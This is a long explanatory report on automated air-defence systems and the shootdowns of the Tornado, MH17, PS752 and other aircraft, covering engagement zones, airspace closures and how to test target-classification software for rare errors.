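The investigators recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the interrogation gate follow the selected track. Crist ordered a correction to the rule about tracks from Iran. Software that combines evidence needs similar safeguards. It should reject any reply it can't match to the track by position, and it should record where every report came from so that five people repeating one mistake count as one source.

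## Automation under time pressure: Patriot, Buk, Tor and interceptor drones

The computer on the USS Vincennes recorded the height and civilian code of Iran Air Flight 655 correctly, but the crew believed they were watching a diving fighter. This might suggest that computers should do more of the work. Designers have been giving them more since the 1970s, because low-flying anti-ship missiles had begun to arrive too fast for crews to handle by hand, not to protect airliners.

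### What the software does and what the operator does

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems: 11 short-range guns and missiles, 11 medium- and long-range missile systems, and six for ballistic missile defence. The operator's job depends on whether the system is in manual or automatic mode.

| Step | Software | Operator in manual mode | Operator in automatic mode |
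|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds echoes and forms tracks | Watches | Watches |
| Classification | Compares each track's speed, height, path and IFF reply with stored criteria | Can question the label | Can question the label if there is time |
| Ranking | Puts the threats in order | Chooses a target | Watches |
| Launch | Works out where the missile can meet the target | Authorises each shot | Can only stop the shot |

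How the software ranks a threat depends on how it classifies it. Suppose it sorts threats by how soon they could reach the battery. A missile 30 km away at 600 metres per second needs 50 seconds, and an aircraft 15 km away at 200 metres per second needs 75, so the missile comes first although it is twice as far away. If the software also puts missiles ahead of aircraft, an aircraft wrongly labelled a missile moves to the front of the queue, where it gets the least scrutiny.

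In automatic mode, five short-range systems (Crotale, Goalkeeper, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1 and Rapier) reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian Tor needs as little as eight seconds, and the long-range S-400 needs nine or ten. These figures are rough, since many come from manufacturers and the trade press. Even so, nobody can reliably read a label, compare it with a second source and cancel a launch in six seconds.

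The equipment's fastest response takes six seconds, typically against a missile that appears at short range. Crews sometimes have longer, and much of the hurry in real shootdowns came from training and expectation.

Since the catalogue appeared in 2021, automation has spread both to networks that link many radars and launchers and to cheap, self-contained weapons. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which Poland also uses, merges tracks from many radars, which gives each battery more evidence about a track, and lets any connected launcher fire at it. In 2025, Ukrainian developers presented Sky Sentinel, an inexpensive machine-gun turret that they said could find a drone, calculate where to aim and shoot with very little human involvement.

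### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, an American Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It appeared to be coming straight at the battery's crew, who interrogated it, got no reply and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard.

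The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the inquiry's findings. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles partly by how they flew and by the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, which made the criteria very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

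Narrower criteria can miss real missiles. Suppose a rule flags anything descending towards the radar at more than 200 metres per second. It will catch every missile that does so, but also every jet landing at an airfield behind the battery. Raising the minimum to 500 metres per second spares the jets but lets slower missiles through. Iraq's arsenal was small, so a much tighter rule would have carried little risk, but nobody had adjusted the software for that war.

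The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could also have checked for an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft were using, but nobody had loaded the codes. Loading them would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

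The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that software chose the target. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

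The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have relabelled the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had spent little time on false alarms. The American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that they had acted "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This reflects very badly on the procedures, since the crew followed them and still did not catch the software's mistake before launching.

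### Two batteries, one mistake

Eleven days later Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, recounts how one battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and reported it to a coordination centre. Seconds later a second battery reported the same missile. The operators at all three sites grew more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles to be fired.

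The batteries' agreement meant little because both used the same kind of radar and the same classification software, so a flight path that fooled one was likely to fool the other. A network that merges tracks would have helped the isolated crew in the Tornado case, but here it passed a false label from one battery to another, and the label then looked like confirmation.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, gives a different account of the last step. He reports that the commander told the battery only to bring its launchers to "ready", but because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready. If so, the commander may not have known that the order would cause the battery to fire.

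The two losses made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign. Bode and Watts connect them with automation bias, which means trusting a computer's output too much. Between the two wars with Iraq, the US Army had grown so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it cut back on the crews' training and experience. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado. The army knew that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but treated this as a bug to be fixed and did not warn the operators.

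Good software makes false alarms harder for a crew to recognise because it makes them rare. If one missile alarm in a hundred is false, a crew might see one false alarm in a year of exercises, or none. They learn from experience that the screen is right, and then have a minute, at night, to recognise a false alarm.

Operators did not always defer to the system, though. A reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries in 2003 described crews wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real, and some were not. The army fired in only 11 engagements, so operators probably held fire on many false tracks. Nobody has published how many mistakes they caught, so we can't tell from the 18 per cent whether they made the system safer or only slowed it down.

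After the shootdowns, Patriot batteries needed specific permission from Air Force controllers before firing. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for crews to ask first.

### What a Buk launcher could see by itself

Unlike the Patriot crew, which had misleading evidence, the crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on 17 July 2014 had hardly any evidence about who was aboard.

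A Buk battalion in the Russian brigade that supplied the launcher normally has 11 vehicles, according to the Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023). These are a command post, a vehicle with the main search radar, and nine launchers, six of which have their own radar. A launcher with its own radar usually has a crew of four, and only its commander may fire. A single launcher of this type crossed into eastern Ukraine early that morning and was in a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi by the afternoon.

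The Buk launcher's radar could search for targets, but only in the direction it was facing. In *The Missile Launcher that Shot Down MH17* (Kazianis, 2014), Doug Richardson, who edited a Jane's publication on missiles, said the launcher had its own IFF system, which could confirm that an aircraft was friendly but could not identify an airliner.

An analyst told the Kyiv Post that Buk's targeting system ignores civilian transponder signals, because military aircraft often use the same modes, and that the crew would have needed a link to air traffic control to identify an airliner. That is true of the equipment as built, but even without a link, a cheap receiver on the launcher could have picked up the position and call sign that Flight 17 was broadcasting.

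Separatists first claimed after the launch that a Ukrainian military transport had been shot down, and some named an An-26, a twin-propeller aircraft that climbs to about 7,500 metres and flies at no more than 150 metres per second. Flight 17 was at about 10,000 metres and flying at 250 metres per second, so the radar's measurements were enough to rule out an An-26. But that altitude and speed were consistent with an Il-76, a large jet transport that Ukraine also flew, so a crew expecting one would have seen nothing wrong.

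The number of airliners overhead should have counted for more. The Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash* reports that 160 crossed the area that day before the airspace closed. If five Ukrainian military aircraft also flew at cruising height, which is a guess, a high, fast track would have been 97 per cent likely to be civilian before considering any other evidence. The investigators also found that the separatists wanted longer-range missiles because Ukrainian military aircraft had started flying higher after the loss of a transport, so the launcher was there to hit aircraft closer to the heights where airliners fly.

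Why the crew fired is still unknown. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) examines one lead, a phone call in which a spotter told a separatist commander that a "bird" was coming, too high to see through the cloud. The commander asked whether it was a reconnaissance aircraft or a big one. The call ended 47 seconds before the probable moment of launch, but a Buk launcher takes at least two and a half minutes to reach full readiness. The prosecutors found no sign that the message reached the crew. It is also uncertain which aircraft the spotter meant, because a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was passing to the north at about the same time.

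In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that someone had fired at the airliner deliberately, "most likely in the mistaken belief that it had been a military aircraft", as FlightGlobal reported. The court accepted Dutch evidence that a Buk launcher acting alone could not tell military from civilian aircraft, according to Dhaka Stream. It held Russia responsible without deciding who had launched the missile. According to the headnote of *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the launch broke the law of war and Russia failed to take steps to reduce the danger to people in civilian aircraft.

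Bode and Watts raise the possibility that the launcher was in an automatic or semi-automatic mode, though no investigation has established this. The mode may not matter much, because the launcher had nothing on board to identify an aircraft as civilian, so any such label would have been a guess.

### A Tor unit pointing the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews expected retaliation and had received warnings of cruise missiles. A Tor unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the airliner, about half a minute apart.

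Iran's accident investigators, who published their final report in March 2021, traced the mistake to the unit's compass heading. The crew had moved the vehicle without realigning it with north, which left every direction on its display wrong by about 107 degrees. The operator therefore saw the airliner in the south-west, at 250 degrees, when it was in the south-east, at about 143 degrees.

The error is easy to miss because so much stays correct. Distance, height and speed are unaffected. The aircraft's course turns through the same angle as its bearing, so an aircraft that is approaching still appears to approach. Only its place on the map is wrong. For a target at distance *R* and a heading error θ, the false position lies

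2*R* sin(θ/2)

from the true one. With an error of 107 degrees, an aircraft 10 km away appears 16 km from where it is. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport turned into an unknown aircraft heading for the capital from the south-west.

The operator reported the target to his command, but the message never reached the coordination centre. He received no answer and fired without the permission his orders required. By the investigators' timeline, about 45 seconds passed between when he noticed the target and the first launch. In the first days, a Revolutionary Guards general had given a figure of ten seconds, which Bode and Watts, writing before the final report, used to argue that the system left almost no time for thought. Forty-five seconds is still short, but it is long enough for an operator to notice that a target he has taken for a cruise missile is climbing.

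Iran's account comes from its investigation of its own armed forces. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but complained that Iran had offered little proof and had not explained why so many precautions failed together. The heading error is plausible and explains both the false bearing and the false course, but it doesn't explain the firing without permission.

The airliner's transponder was working, and flight-tracking websites were showing its position. Software that compared this broadcast position with the radar track would have found them 107 degrees apart and concluded that the track was a different aircraft. Comparing the two for several airliners would have exposed the fault, because all of them would have been off by the same angle. A civilian interrogator on the unit's vehicle would have matched even a single airliner's reply to its radar echo by distance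 and bearing, because the same wrong heading would have affected both bearings.

### Flight 8243 and the drones over Grozny

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew had lost satellite navigation and abandoned two approaches in poor visibility when something struck the aircraft from outside. The flight controls were badly damaged, so the pilots steered largely with the engines as they crossed the Caspian Sea to Aktau in Kazakhstan. The aircraft crashed short of the runway there, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

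Kazakhstan's investigators said in a preliminary report in February 2025 that they had found many holes in the rear of the aircraft and pieces of metal that were not part of it. They did not identify a weapon. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told his Azerbaijani counterpart that Russian air defences had launched two missiles, which exploded about ten metres from the airliner. He mentioned Ukrainian drones in the area and technical faults in the Russian system.

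That leaves the identification step unclear. Either the airliner was mistaken for a drone, by the crew or the software, or the missiles were fired at a drone and the airliner set off their fuzes. The first seems more likely. One stray missile might pass within ten metres of an airliner by accident, but two very probably would not unless a drone was flying right beside it. If the second explanation is true, better identification of the target would not have saved anyone, and the system lacked a check for other aircraft near the missiles' path.

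Navigation interference plausibly made either mistake easier. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, lost the aircraft's position near Grozny and at times received false ones, so a battery relying on the broadcast would have had a missing or contradictory position for the airliner. Jamming meant to confuse drones had degraded the signal that distinguished the airliner from them. The approach controller was in radio contact with the crew throughout their attempts to land, and so knew what the aircraft was.

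Azerbaijani sources told Reuters soon after the crash that the weapon was a Pantsir-S, which is related to one of the six-second systems in the catalogue. Russia has not published the unit's settings or track log, which would show whether a person chose the target.

### Drones that hunt drones

A guided missile can cost far more than the drone it destroys, so Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones, many of which ram their targets or explode beside them. These interceptors cost a few thousand dollars and fly at around 300 km/h, fast enough to catch a Shahed.

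With interceptor drones, a person usually starts the attack. Radars or microphones on the ground detect a drone, a crew launches an interceptor towards it, and the pilot steers by video until the target comes into view. The pilot then marks it on the screen, and in models with automatic homing, software flies the last stretch so that the attack can continue if jamming cuts the video link.

The simplest seeker software tracks a patch of pixels without recognising what it shows. It saves a small square of pixels around the marked object, slides that square over the next frame and picks the position where the difference is smallest. It then saves a fresh square and repeats. It will follow a Shahed, a light aircraft or the edge of a cloud equally well, because identifying the target is left to the pilot. More advanced software uses a neural network trained on pictures of drones, which can find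 a target on its own but can also mistake something else for one.

The steering also works the same way whether the target is a civilian or military aircraft. If the line from the interceptor to the target swings by 2 degrees a second, a typical guidance rule turns the interceptor at three or four times that rate until the line stops swinging and the two are on a collision course.

An interceptor's seeker has little time to correct a mistake. A person would need roughly 13 pixels across a Shahed's 2.5-metre wingspan to identify the type. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 40-degree field of view provides that many only within about 180 metres. An interceptor flying at 80 metres per second covers that distance in six seconds when chasing a Shahed flying at 50, and in less than a second and a half when approaching head-on.

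Some developers are automating more than the final stage. According to the OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, one system tried in combat in the Kharkiv region finds, tracks and destroys Shaheds with 95 per cent of the process automated. The percentage doesn't show which steps a person still performs. The remaining 5 per cent could be a person confirming what the target is, which would leave the harder part to a human, or a person pressing "start" before any target has appeared, which would make the system an autonomous weapon in the full sense. The entry mentions no check for civilian aircraft.

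Over Ukraine, the main safeguard against interceptor drones hitting airliners is the closed airspace, where no airliners have flown since February 2022. But Ukrainian crews hunt Shaheds from helicopters and small propeller aircraft, which fly low and slowly near the drones, where interceptors search for targets. Poland and Romania began to introduce the American-made Merops interceptor in late 2025, and in peacetime they have crop-dusters, air ambulances and training aircraft in their airspace.

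An interceptor drone cannot reach an airliner at cruising height, which flies far above it and three times as fast, but it can easily catch a two-seat aircraft flying at 55 metres per second. Interceptor drones have one advantage over missiles, which is that the pilot can break off a second before impact as long as the video link holds. Automatic homing is most useful after the link has failed, when nobody can break off the attack.

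### Would a machine have done better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case that it could. A machine has no life to protect, so it doesn't have to shoot first. It doesn't panic, tire or distort new information to fit an existing belief, a failing Arkin connects with the Vincennes. It can also compare more sources than a person can in the same time, and it won't skip a check because earlier ones were uneventful.

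Flight 752 is the best evidence for Arkin's view. The operator had orders to wait for permission to fire but did not wait. Software with the same rule would have held fire while the airliner flew past. Fear of a cruise missile very probably drove the operator's decision, and Arkin's machine would have no fear. But the same software would have accepted the 107-degree heading error, because nothing on the vehicle contradicted it. If a commander had set it to fire without permission during an alert, it would have found the track far from every civilian air route and treated that as evidence of an attack.

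The Tornado shootdown is evidence against the argument that automation would prevent errors caused by fear. The Patriot crew's fear may have played a part, but the software misclassified the aircraft as a missile by applying its criteria exactly as written. A fully automatic battery would have fired at least as soon. The board of inquiry's remedy was to keep tracking the object until the software corrected its classification. That is hard to write as a rule, because the missile may be real and aimed at the battery's own radar, and it is unclear how long the battery should wait.

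Critics of automation argue that a person can sense when something is odd. The captain of the USS Sides, watching Flight 655, noticed that the supposed F-14 wasn't behaving like one. A Patriot operator might have asked why Iraq would fire an anti-radiation missile along the route that coalition jets were using to come home. Hawley complained that the Patriot software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations of this kind. But the people in these cases mostly had no such doubts, or didn't act on them. The crews in Kuwait and Tehran and on the Vincennes were all expecting an attack, and each mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat.

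Bode and Watts argue that operators have real control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know the wider situation, and can question the machine's choice. The Patriot crew did not properly meet any of these conditions. Bode and Watts also argue that decades of air defence have made a token human role seem normal. The Patriot evidence supports this well. Flights 17 and 752 support it less, because nothing public shows that automation chose either target. The missing data source and misaligned vehicle in those cases would also have misled a crew using equipment from the 1960s.

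Flight 17 does not clearly support either side of the debate over automation. Better analysis of the data would not have helped, because the launcher had almost no data. A more careful crew would have avoided the shooting only by refusing to fire at anything it could not identify. Software could apply that rule without exception, but it could equally well be set to fire at unidentified aircraft, and whoever sent the launcher would have chosen the setting.

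These shootdowns are also a biased sample because they are all failures. Outside the two Patriot losses, the software's part was either small or unknown. A fair comparison would need logs of every track that software classified as hostile and every track that an operator declined to shoot, along with what each aircraft turned out to be. Armed forces have such records but don't publish them.

On the present evidence, software is better suited to blocking a launch than to ordering one. A lock triggered by a matching civilian transponder signal would very likely have stopped the shots at Flights 17 and 752, provided that the Tor interrogated the airliner directly instead of relying on its broadcast position. It might also have stopped those at Flight 8243, since satellite jamming doesn't prevent a transponder from answering. It would not have protected the Tornado, whose transponder was probably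 dead. Operators would also have to want the lock fitted, and the people who sent a lone Buk launcher across a border at night did so without the command post and search radar that would have given its crew a better idea of the traffic overhead.

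## Limits set before firing: zones, closed airspace and testing

Commanders and governments decide in advance where crews may fire and where aircraft may fly, so that less depends on identifying each aircraft in the last few minutes before firing. A crew that misidentifies an aircraft can't shoot down an airliner if none is within the missile's reach.

### Zones for missiles and zones for fighters

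A *missile engagement zone* is a block of airspace that surface-to-air missiles defend. Commanders keep friendly aircraft out of it, so missile crews can treat anything that enters as probably hostile. Friendly pilots who have to cross it use narrow corridors where the crews do not fire. In a *fighter engagement zone*, fighters engage intruders and missile crews normally hold fire.

A missile zone is dangerous for anyone who enters it by mistake, such as a pilot with a damaged aircraft and a dead radio, or an airliner flying around a storm. The enemy can locate corridors by tracking friendly aircraft on radar, so commanders have to move the corridors often, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. After each move, some pilot or battery may still be using the old map. A fighter zone avoids both problems, but the defender has to keep fighters in the air and hold back missiles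 that could reach the intruder.

Long-range missiles make it harder to keep missile and fighter zones apart. A missile with a range of 20 km covers about 1,250 square kilometres, and one with a range of 100 km covers 25 times as much. In Europe, Patriot could reach almost everywhere that fighters could. In the early 1990s the US armed forces therefore began testing joint zones, in which missiles and fighters share the same airspace. A Patriot battery could not establish by itself that an aircraft was hostile, so it needed a higher headquarters to tell it. In a large battle, these messages could overload the data network and arrive late.

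Commanders also set how freely crews may fire. Under "weapons free", a crew may shoot at anything it has not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" allows it only in self-defence or on a direct order.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot was on permanent hold against aircraft, and its crews fired only at Iraqi ballistic missiles. Aircraft violated the army's air-defence areas many times, but ground-based missiles hit no friendly aircraft. Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against enemy aircraft. The coalition could accept this because its fighters controlled the sky, but a country with few fighters would give up most of its air defence by doing the same. In 2003 Patriot crews had more freedom to fire, and they shot down two friendly jets.

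### Who can close the sky to airliners

Each state controls the airspace over its own territory and can close it, but no other state can force it to do so. Over the high seas, a state can publish warnings but can't deny aircraft access. An airline's home government can forbid it to enter foreign airspace, and the airline can refuse to fly there even if every government allows it. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones* (2023) gives the main responsibility to the state that manages the airspace. In a war, that state may have lost control of part of its territory or may be firing missiles itself.

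A state that closes a route loses the fees airlines pay to fly over it, and may have to admit that it expects an attack or has lost control of an area. A 500 km detour adds 33 minutes at cruising speed, and a large twin-engine jet burns nearly four tonnes of fuel in that time. The extra fuel leaves less weight for passengers and cargo, and detours crowd the routes that remain open.

States sometimes compromise by closing only the lower airspace. Three days before Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down, Ukraine closed the airspace over its eastern war zone up to 32,000 feet. The airliner was flying legally at 33,000 feet, well within the reach of a Buk missile. A height limit also fails in an emergency, because an airliner that loses cabin pressure must descend to about 10,000 feet within minutes.

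Height limits remain common where the main threat is a small missile. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Conflict Zones Advisories* list includes notes on Ethiopia, Niger, Myanmar and part of the Democratic Republic of Congo that apply only below flight level 260, or about 7,900 metres. ICAO puts the reach of shoulder-launched missiles at more than 7,600 metres above the ground. But pilots measure flight levels from a standard pressure close to that at sea level, and Addis Ababa is about 2,350 metres above sea level, so an airliner at flight level 260 is only about 5,600 metres above the city. Most shoulder-launched missiles can't climb that high, but by ICAO's figure the best ones can.

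### Deciding under uncertainty

ICAO's method for assessing a route scores a possible attack out of ten on its likelihood, its consequences and the aircraft's remaining vulnerability, then adds the three scores. For example, an unlikely attack (2) that would kill hundreds of people (10) on an unprotected aircraft (10) scores 22 out of 30, which counts as "medium-high".

Adding the scores is crude. In a war with frequent missile fire (9) and the same consequences (10), closing the airspace might reduce vulnerability to 1. The total would still be 20, also medium-high, even though there would be no airliner to hit. Multiplying the scores is more sensible, since it would give 200 for the first case and 90 for the second.

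ICAO leaves room for judgement, and its advice on closing airspace is better than its calculations. It recommends a precautionary approach, in which a lack of evidence is no reason to delay. It also advises states to consider closing the airspace temporarily if the danger rises suddenly, and finishing the assessment afterwards.

Where flights continue, ICAO wants the armed forces in a conflict to start coordinating with air traffic control, so that military units can identify civil aircraft. Airlines should help by keeping transponders, weather radar and lights on. Controllers and commanders can also agree on a corridor for flights that can't avoid the area. A civilian corridor, unlike a military one, has to be public, so an enemy will know where it is and may try to use it.

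### The Gulf in 2026

EASA's warning *Airspace of the Middle East and Persian Gulf* (2026) covered eleven countries at all altitudes on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began striking Iran. In April the agency allowed limited exceptions at high altitude over parts of Saudi Arabia and Oman, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU extends airspace warning over Middle East, Gulf until April 24* (2026). By 24 June, during a ceasefire, EASA was advising airlines to avoid only Iran, Iraq and Lebanon and to be cautious elsewhere in the region.

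The agency let the regional bulletin expire on 8 July because short-term tensions had eased, as it explained in *Revised conflict zone advisories for Middle East* (2026). Six days later, in *Airspace of the Persian Gulf and Gulf of Oman* (2026), it told airlines to stay out of Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and part of the Gulf of Oman at all altitudes. One reason it gave was that national and American air defences had been activated, which made misidentification more likely. It also doubted that governments could close airspace quickly enough, since military activity might begin with little or no warning.

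EASA could not have known that the ceasefire would break down that week, but the reversal is a good reason to reopen airspace more slowly than it is closed. ICAO's suggested criteria for reopening include a sustained ceasefire and air-defence forces having stood down. In June EASA had described Iran's air defences as on high alert nationwide, which was a reason to doubt that the calm would last.

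These bulletins are recommendations. GDN Online reported in July that European airlines could still use the airspace if their own risk assessments showed they could fly safely, though many usually follow EASA's advice. The Jerusalem Post's *EU aviation safety agency narrows Gulf airspace warning* reports that the agency narrowed the Gulf warning at the end of August. Xinhua's *EASA warns airlines to avoid parts of Saudi airspace amid regional escalation* (2026) reports that a month later the agency, again citing misidentification, warned airlines away from part of Saudi Arabia's airspace after Houthi attacks deep inside the country.

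Singapore Airlines extended its Dubai cancellations to 1 December, although EASA's airspace warnings were then due to end on 16 November (Corry, *EASA extends Middle East suspensions to November 16*, 2026). EASA has since extended its warnings for most of the Middle East to 31 January 2027 (24 Orë, *Agjencia evropiane e aviacionit zgjat paralajmërimet për hapësirën ajrore të Lindjes së Mesme*, 2026).

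### Next door to the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's own airspace remains closed to airliners, but its neighbours have to decide each night whether to close theirs. In September 2025 at least 19 Russian drones entered Poland from Belarus, and Polish and allied forces shot down up to four of them. *A Three-Body Problem* (Graef and Oliker, 2025) reports that none turned out to be armed. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned Poland that drones were coming. Poland closed several airports that night, including Warsaw's main one.

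Poland then restricted flying below about 3 km along its eastern border. Light aircraft could still fly there by day if their pilots filed a flight plan, kept a transponder on and stayed in radio contact. This is better than a complete ban because it gives air-defence crews a way to recognise the light aircraft still flying there.

Reports of drones also disrupted airports elsewhere in Europe that autumn, and Graef and Oliker note that some of the objects were not drones. Airports can reasonably close on weak evidence because a needless closure only delays people, but the same evidence would be a very poor reason to fire. Graef and Oliker also want governments to settle whether the police or the military should respond to a drone of uncertain origin. This matters because only some of the possible responders have access to the military air picture.

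### Limits for an autonomous weapon

ICAO warns that long-range missiles with more automated target selection may create additional unintended risks. The people who activate an autonomous weapon can reduce those risks by setting limits that the software cannot change. US policy requires such a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. The ICRC has recommended limits on targets, duration and area since 2021.

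In this example, a battery defends a power station against propeller-driven attack drones. The weapon may fire by itself only when all seven conditions hold.

| Limit | Setting | Civilian aircraft it would protect | Civilian aircraft it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 10 km of the station | Airliner on an airway 30 km away | Rescue helicopter flying to the station |
| Height | Below 1,500 metres | Airliner cruising overhead | Crop-duster over a nearby field |
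| Speed | 40 to 60 metres per second | Airliner landing at 70 | Two-seat sports aircraft at 55 |
| Target type | Propeller-driven attack drones | Helicopter | Amateur's A-22, which looks like the version converted into a drone |
| Duration | During a raid alert, for at most an hour | Training aircraft that takes off next morning | Air ambulance called out during the raid |
| Independent checks | No matching transponder signal; radar and camera both indicate a drone | Light aircraft with a dead transponder that the camera shows clearly | Light aircraft without a transponder that both sensors misclassify |
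| Unknown tracks | Hold fire | Home-built aircraft that fits no known type | Rare survey plane that the software confidently labels a drone |

The permitted area has to contain the missile as well as the target. In October 2001 a missile from a Ukrainian military exercise apparently hit Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 over the Black Sea, far from its intended target, killing all 78 people on board. A missile flying at 800 metres per second travels another 8 km in the ten seconds after a miss. The launcher should calculate where the missile would go if it missed, and the missile should destroy itself before it leaves the permitted area.

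The software must also locate the area correctly. A Tor vehicle with the same 107-degree heading error as the one near Tehran would put most zones in the wrong place. A heading error would not move a circle centred on the vehicle, which is a good reason to add a maximum range to any more complicated boundary.

When the time limit expires or the link to headquarters fails, the weapon should not fire autonomously again until a commander renews permission. In a long raid, this will sometimes let a drone through while the crew is busy.

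Adding more limits helps airliners much more than light aircraft. An airliner at cruising height is far outside the height and speed limits for a target, so one measurement error is unlikely to endanger it. A sports aircraft near the power station during a raid can meet the first three conditions and may also resemble a drone. Its safety then depends on the conditions in the last two rows of the table, and on flight restrictions like Poland's that keep most such aircraft away or make them identify themselves.

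The enemy can also learn the limits. If its drones start flying at 2,000 metres, or with jet engines at 100 metres per second, the weapon will hold fire and leave the decision to its crew. Commanders will want to widen the limits, which would expose civilian aircraft that the old limits excluded. They should widen them only after testing how the weapon responds to those kinds of aircraft.

### Testing for rare errors

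Suppose software wrongly labels a civilian aircraft as hostile with probability *p* each time. The chance that it makes no such error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester sees no errors, the largest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

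*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an error. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the same claim then requires about 470,000 trials.

A battery that tracks 1,000 civilian flights a day would need 300 days to record 300,000. Even with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, it would mislabel three or four flights a year as hostile. That may be acceptable if several other limits could still prevent a launch after a wrong label, but not if the label alone is enough to fire.

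The trials also have to be independent. If software classifies one airliner 300 times as it flies past, that counts as little more than one trial, because whatever causes an error in one classification will probably cause the same error in the others. Repeated flights by the same aircraft on the same route every morning also add less evidence than flights by new aircraft on new routes.

The bound applies only to the mixture of aircraft in the test. If 300,000 flights include 30 by firefighting aircraft, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate for firefighting aircraft is below about 10 per cent. Testers should publish a separate bound for each group that matters, including light aircraft, helicopters and airliners with failed transponders.

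### What recordings and simulations can add

The cheapest large test runs the software on live or recorded traffic with the launcher disconnected. The sensors, weather and equipment faults are real, and testers can establish afterwards what nearly every aircraft was. But the test can be circular if they take the correct answers from the same transponder signals that the software uses. They should also run the software without those signals to find out how well the radar and camera work on their own. Peacetime recordings contain few attackers and little jamming, so testers can't use them to measure how many attackers the software would miss or how it would perform in a raid.

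Simulation can supply the missing cases. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a dead transponder, so that 300,000 ordinary flights include only about 300 of them. A tester can simulate 10,000 such flights instead. If none produces an error, the rate for that group is below 3 in 10,000, and the group adds at most

1/1,000 × 3/10,000 = 3 in 10 million

to the overall error rate. The tester still has to test the other 999 flights in every 1,000, and the calculation is only as good as the estimate that one transponder in 1,000 is dead.

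Testing in simulation also assumes that the simulated sensors behave like real ones, but radar classifiers have done better on simulated aircraft than on radar measurements of real ones. Extra runs can't reveal or correct a fault in the simulator. For example, a simulation of the Vincennes incident would probably have left out the layers of air that may have carried a military code from the airfield to the ship. Testers need real flights to check the simulator, especially in the rare conditions for which they rely on it most.

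A software update weakens all of this evidence. Suppose the first version makes five errors in 300,000 recorded flights. Engineers correct the five cases, rerun the same recordings and find no errors. They can't claim an error rate below 1 in 100,000, because they adjusted the software to fit those flights. The second run can reveal new faults, but the engineers need recordings they haven't used before to support that claim.

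Changes by the enemy can have the same effect even if the software stays the same. A new jammer can degrade the signals from airliners as well as from attackers, and civilian flights that detour around the fighting may no longer resemble the ones in the test. If the enemy introduces a new drone, engineers will usually retrain the classifier to recognise it, and the retraining can change how the classifier labels light aircraft. At 1,000 flights a day, a new test takes most of a year, while drone designs in Ukraine can change within months, so a defender who waits for the full test will often be using out-of-date software. If the defender installs each update at once, the crew should make the decision to fire until enough new flights have been recorded.

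## Identifying people on the ground

An airliner has a registration, a flight plan and usually a transponder, while a civilian on foot has none of these. There is also no equivalent of air traffic control to tell an attacker who is crossing a particular field at a given time.

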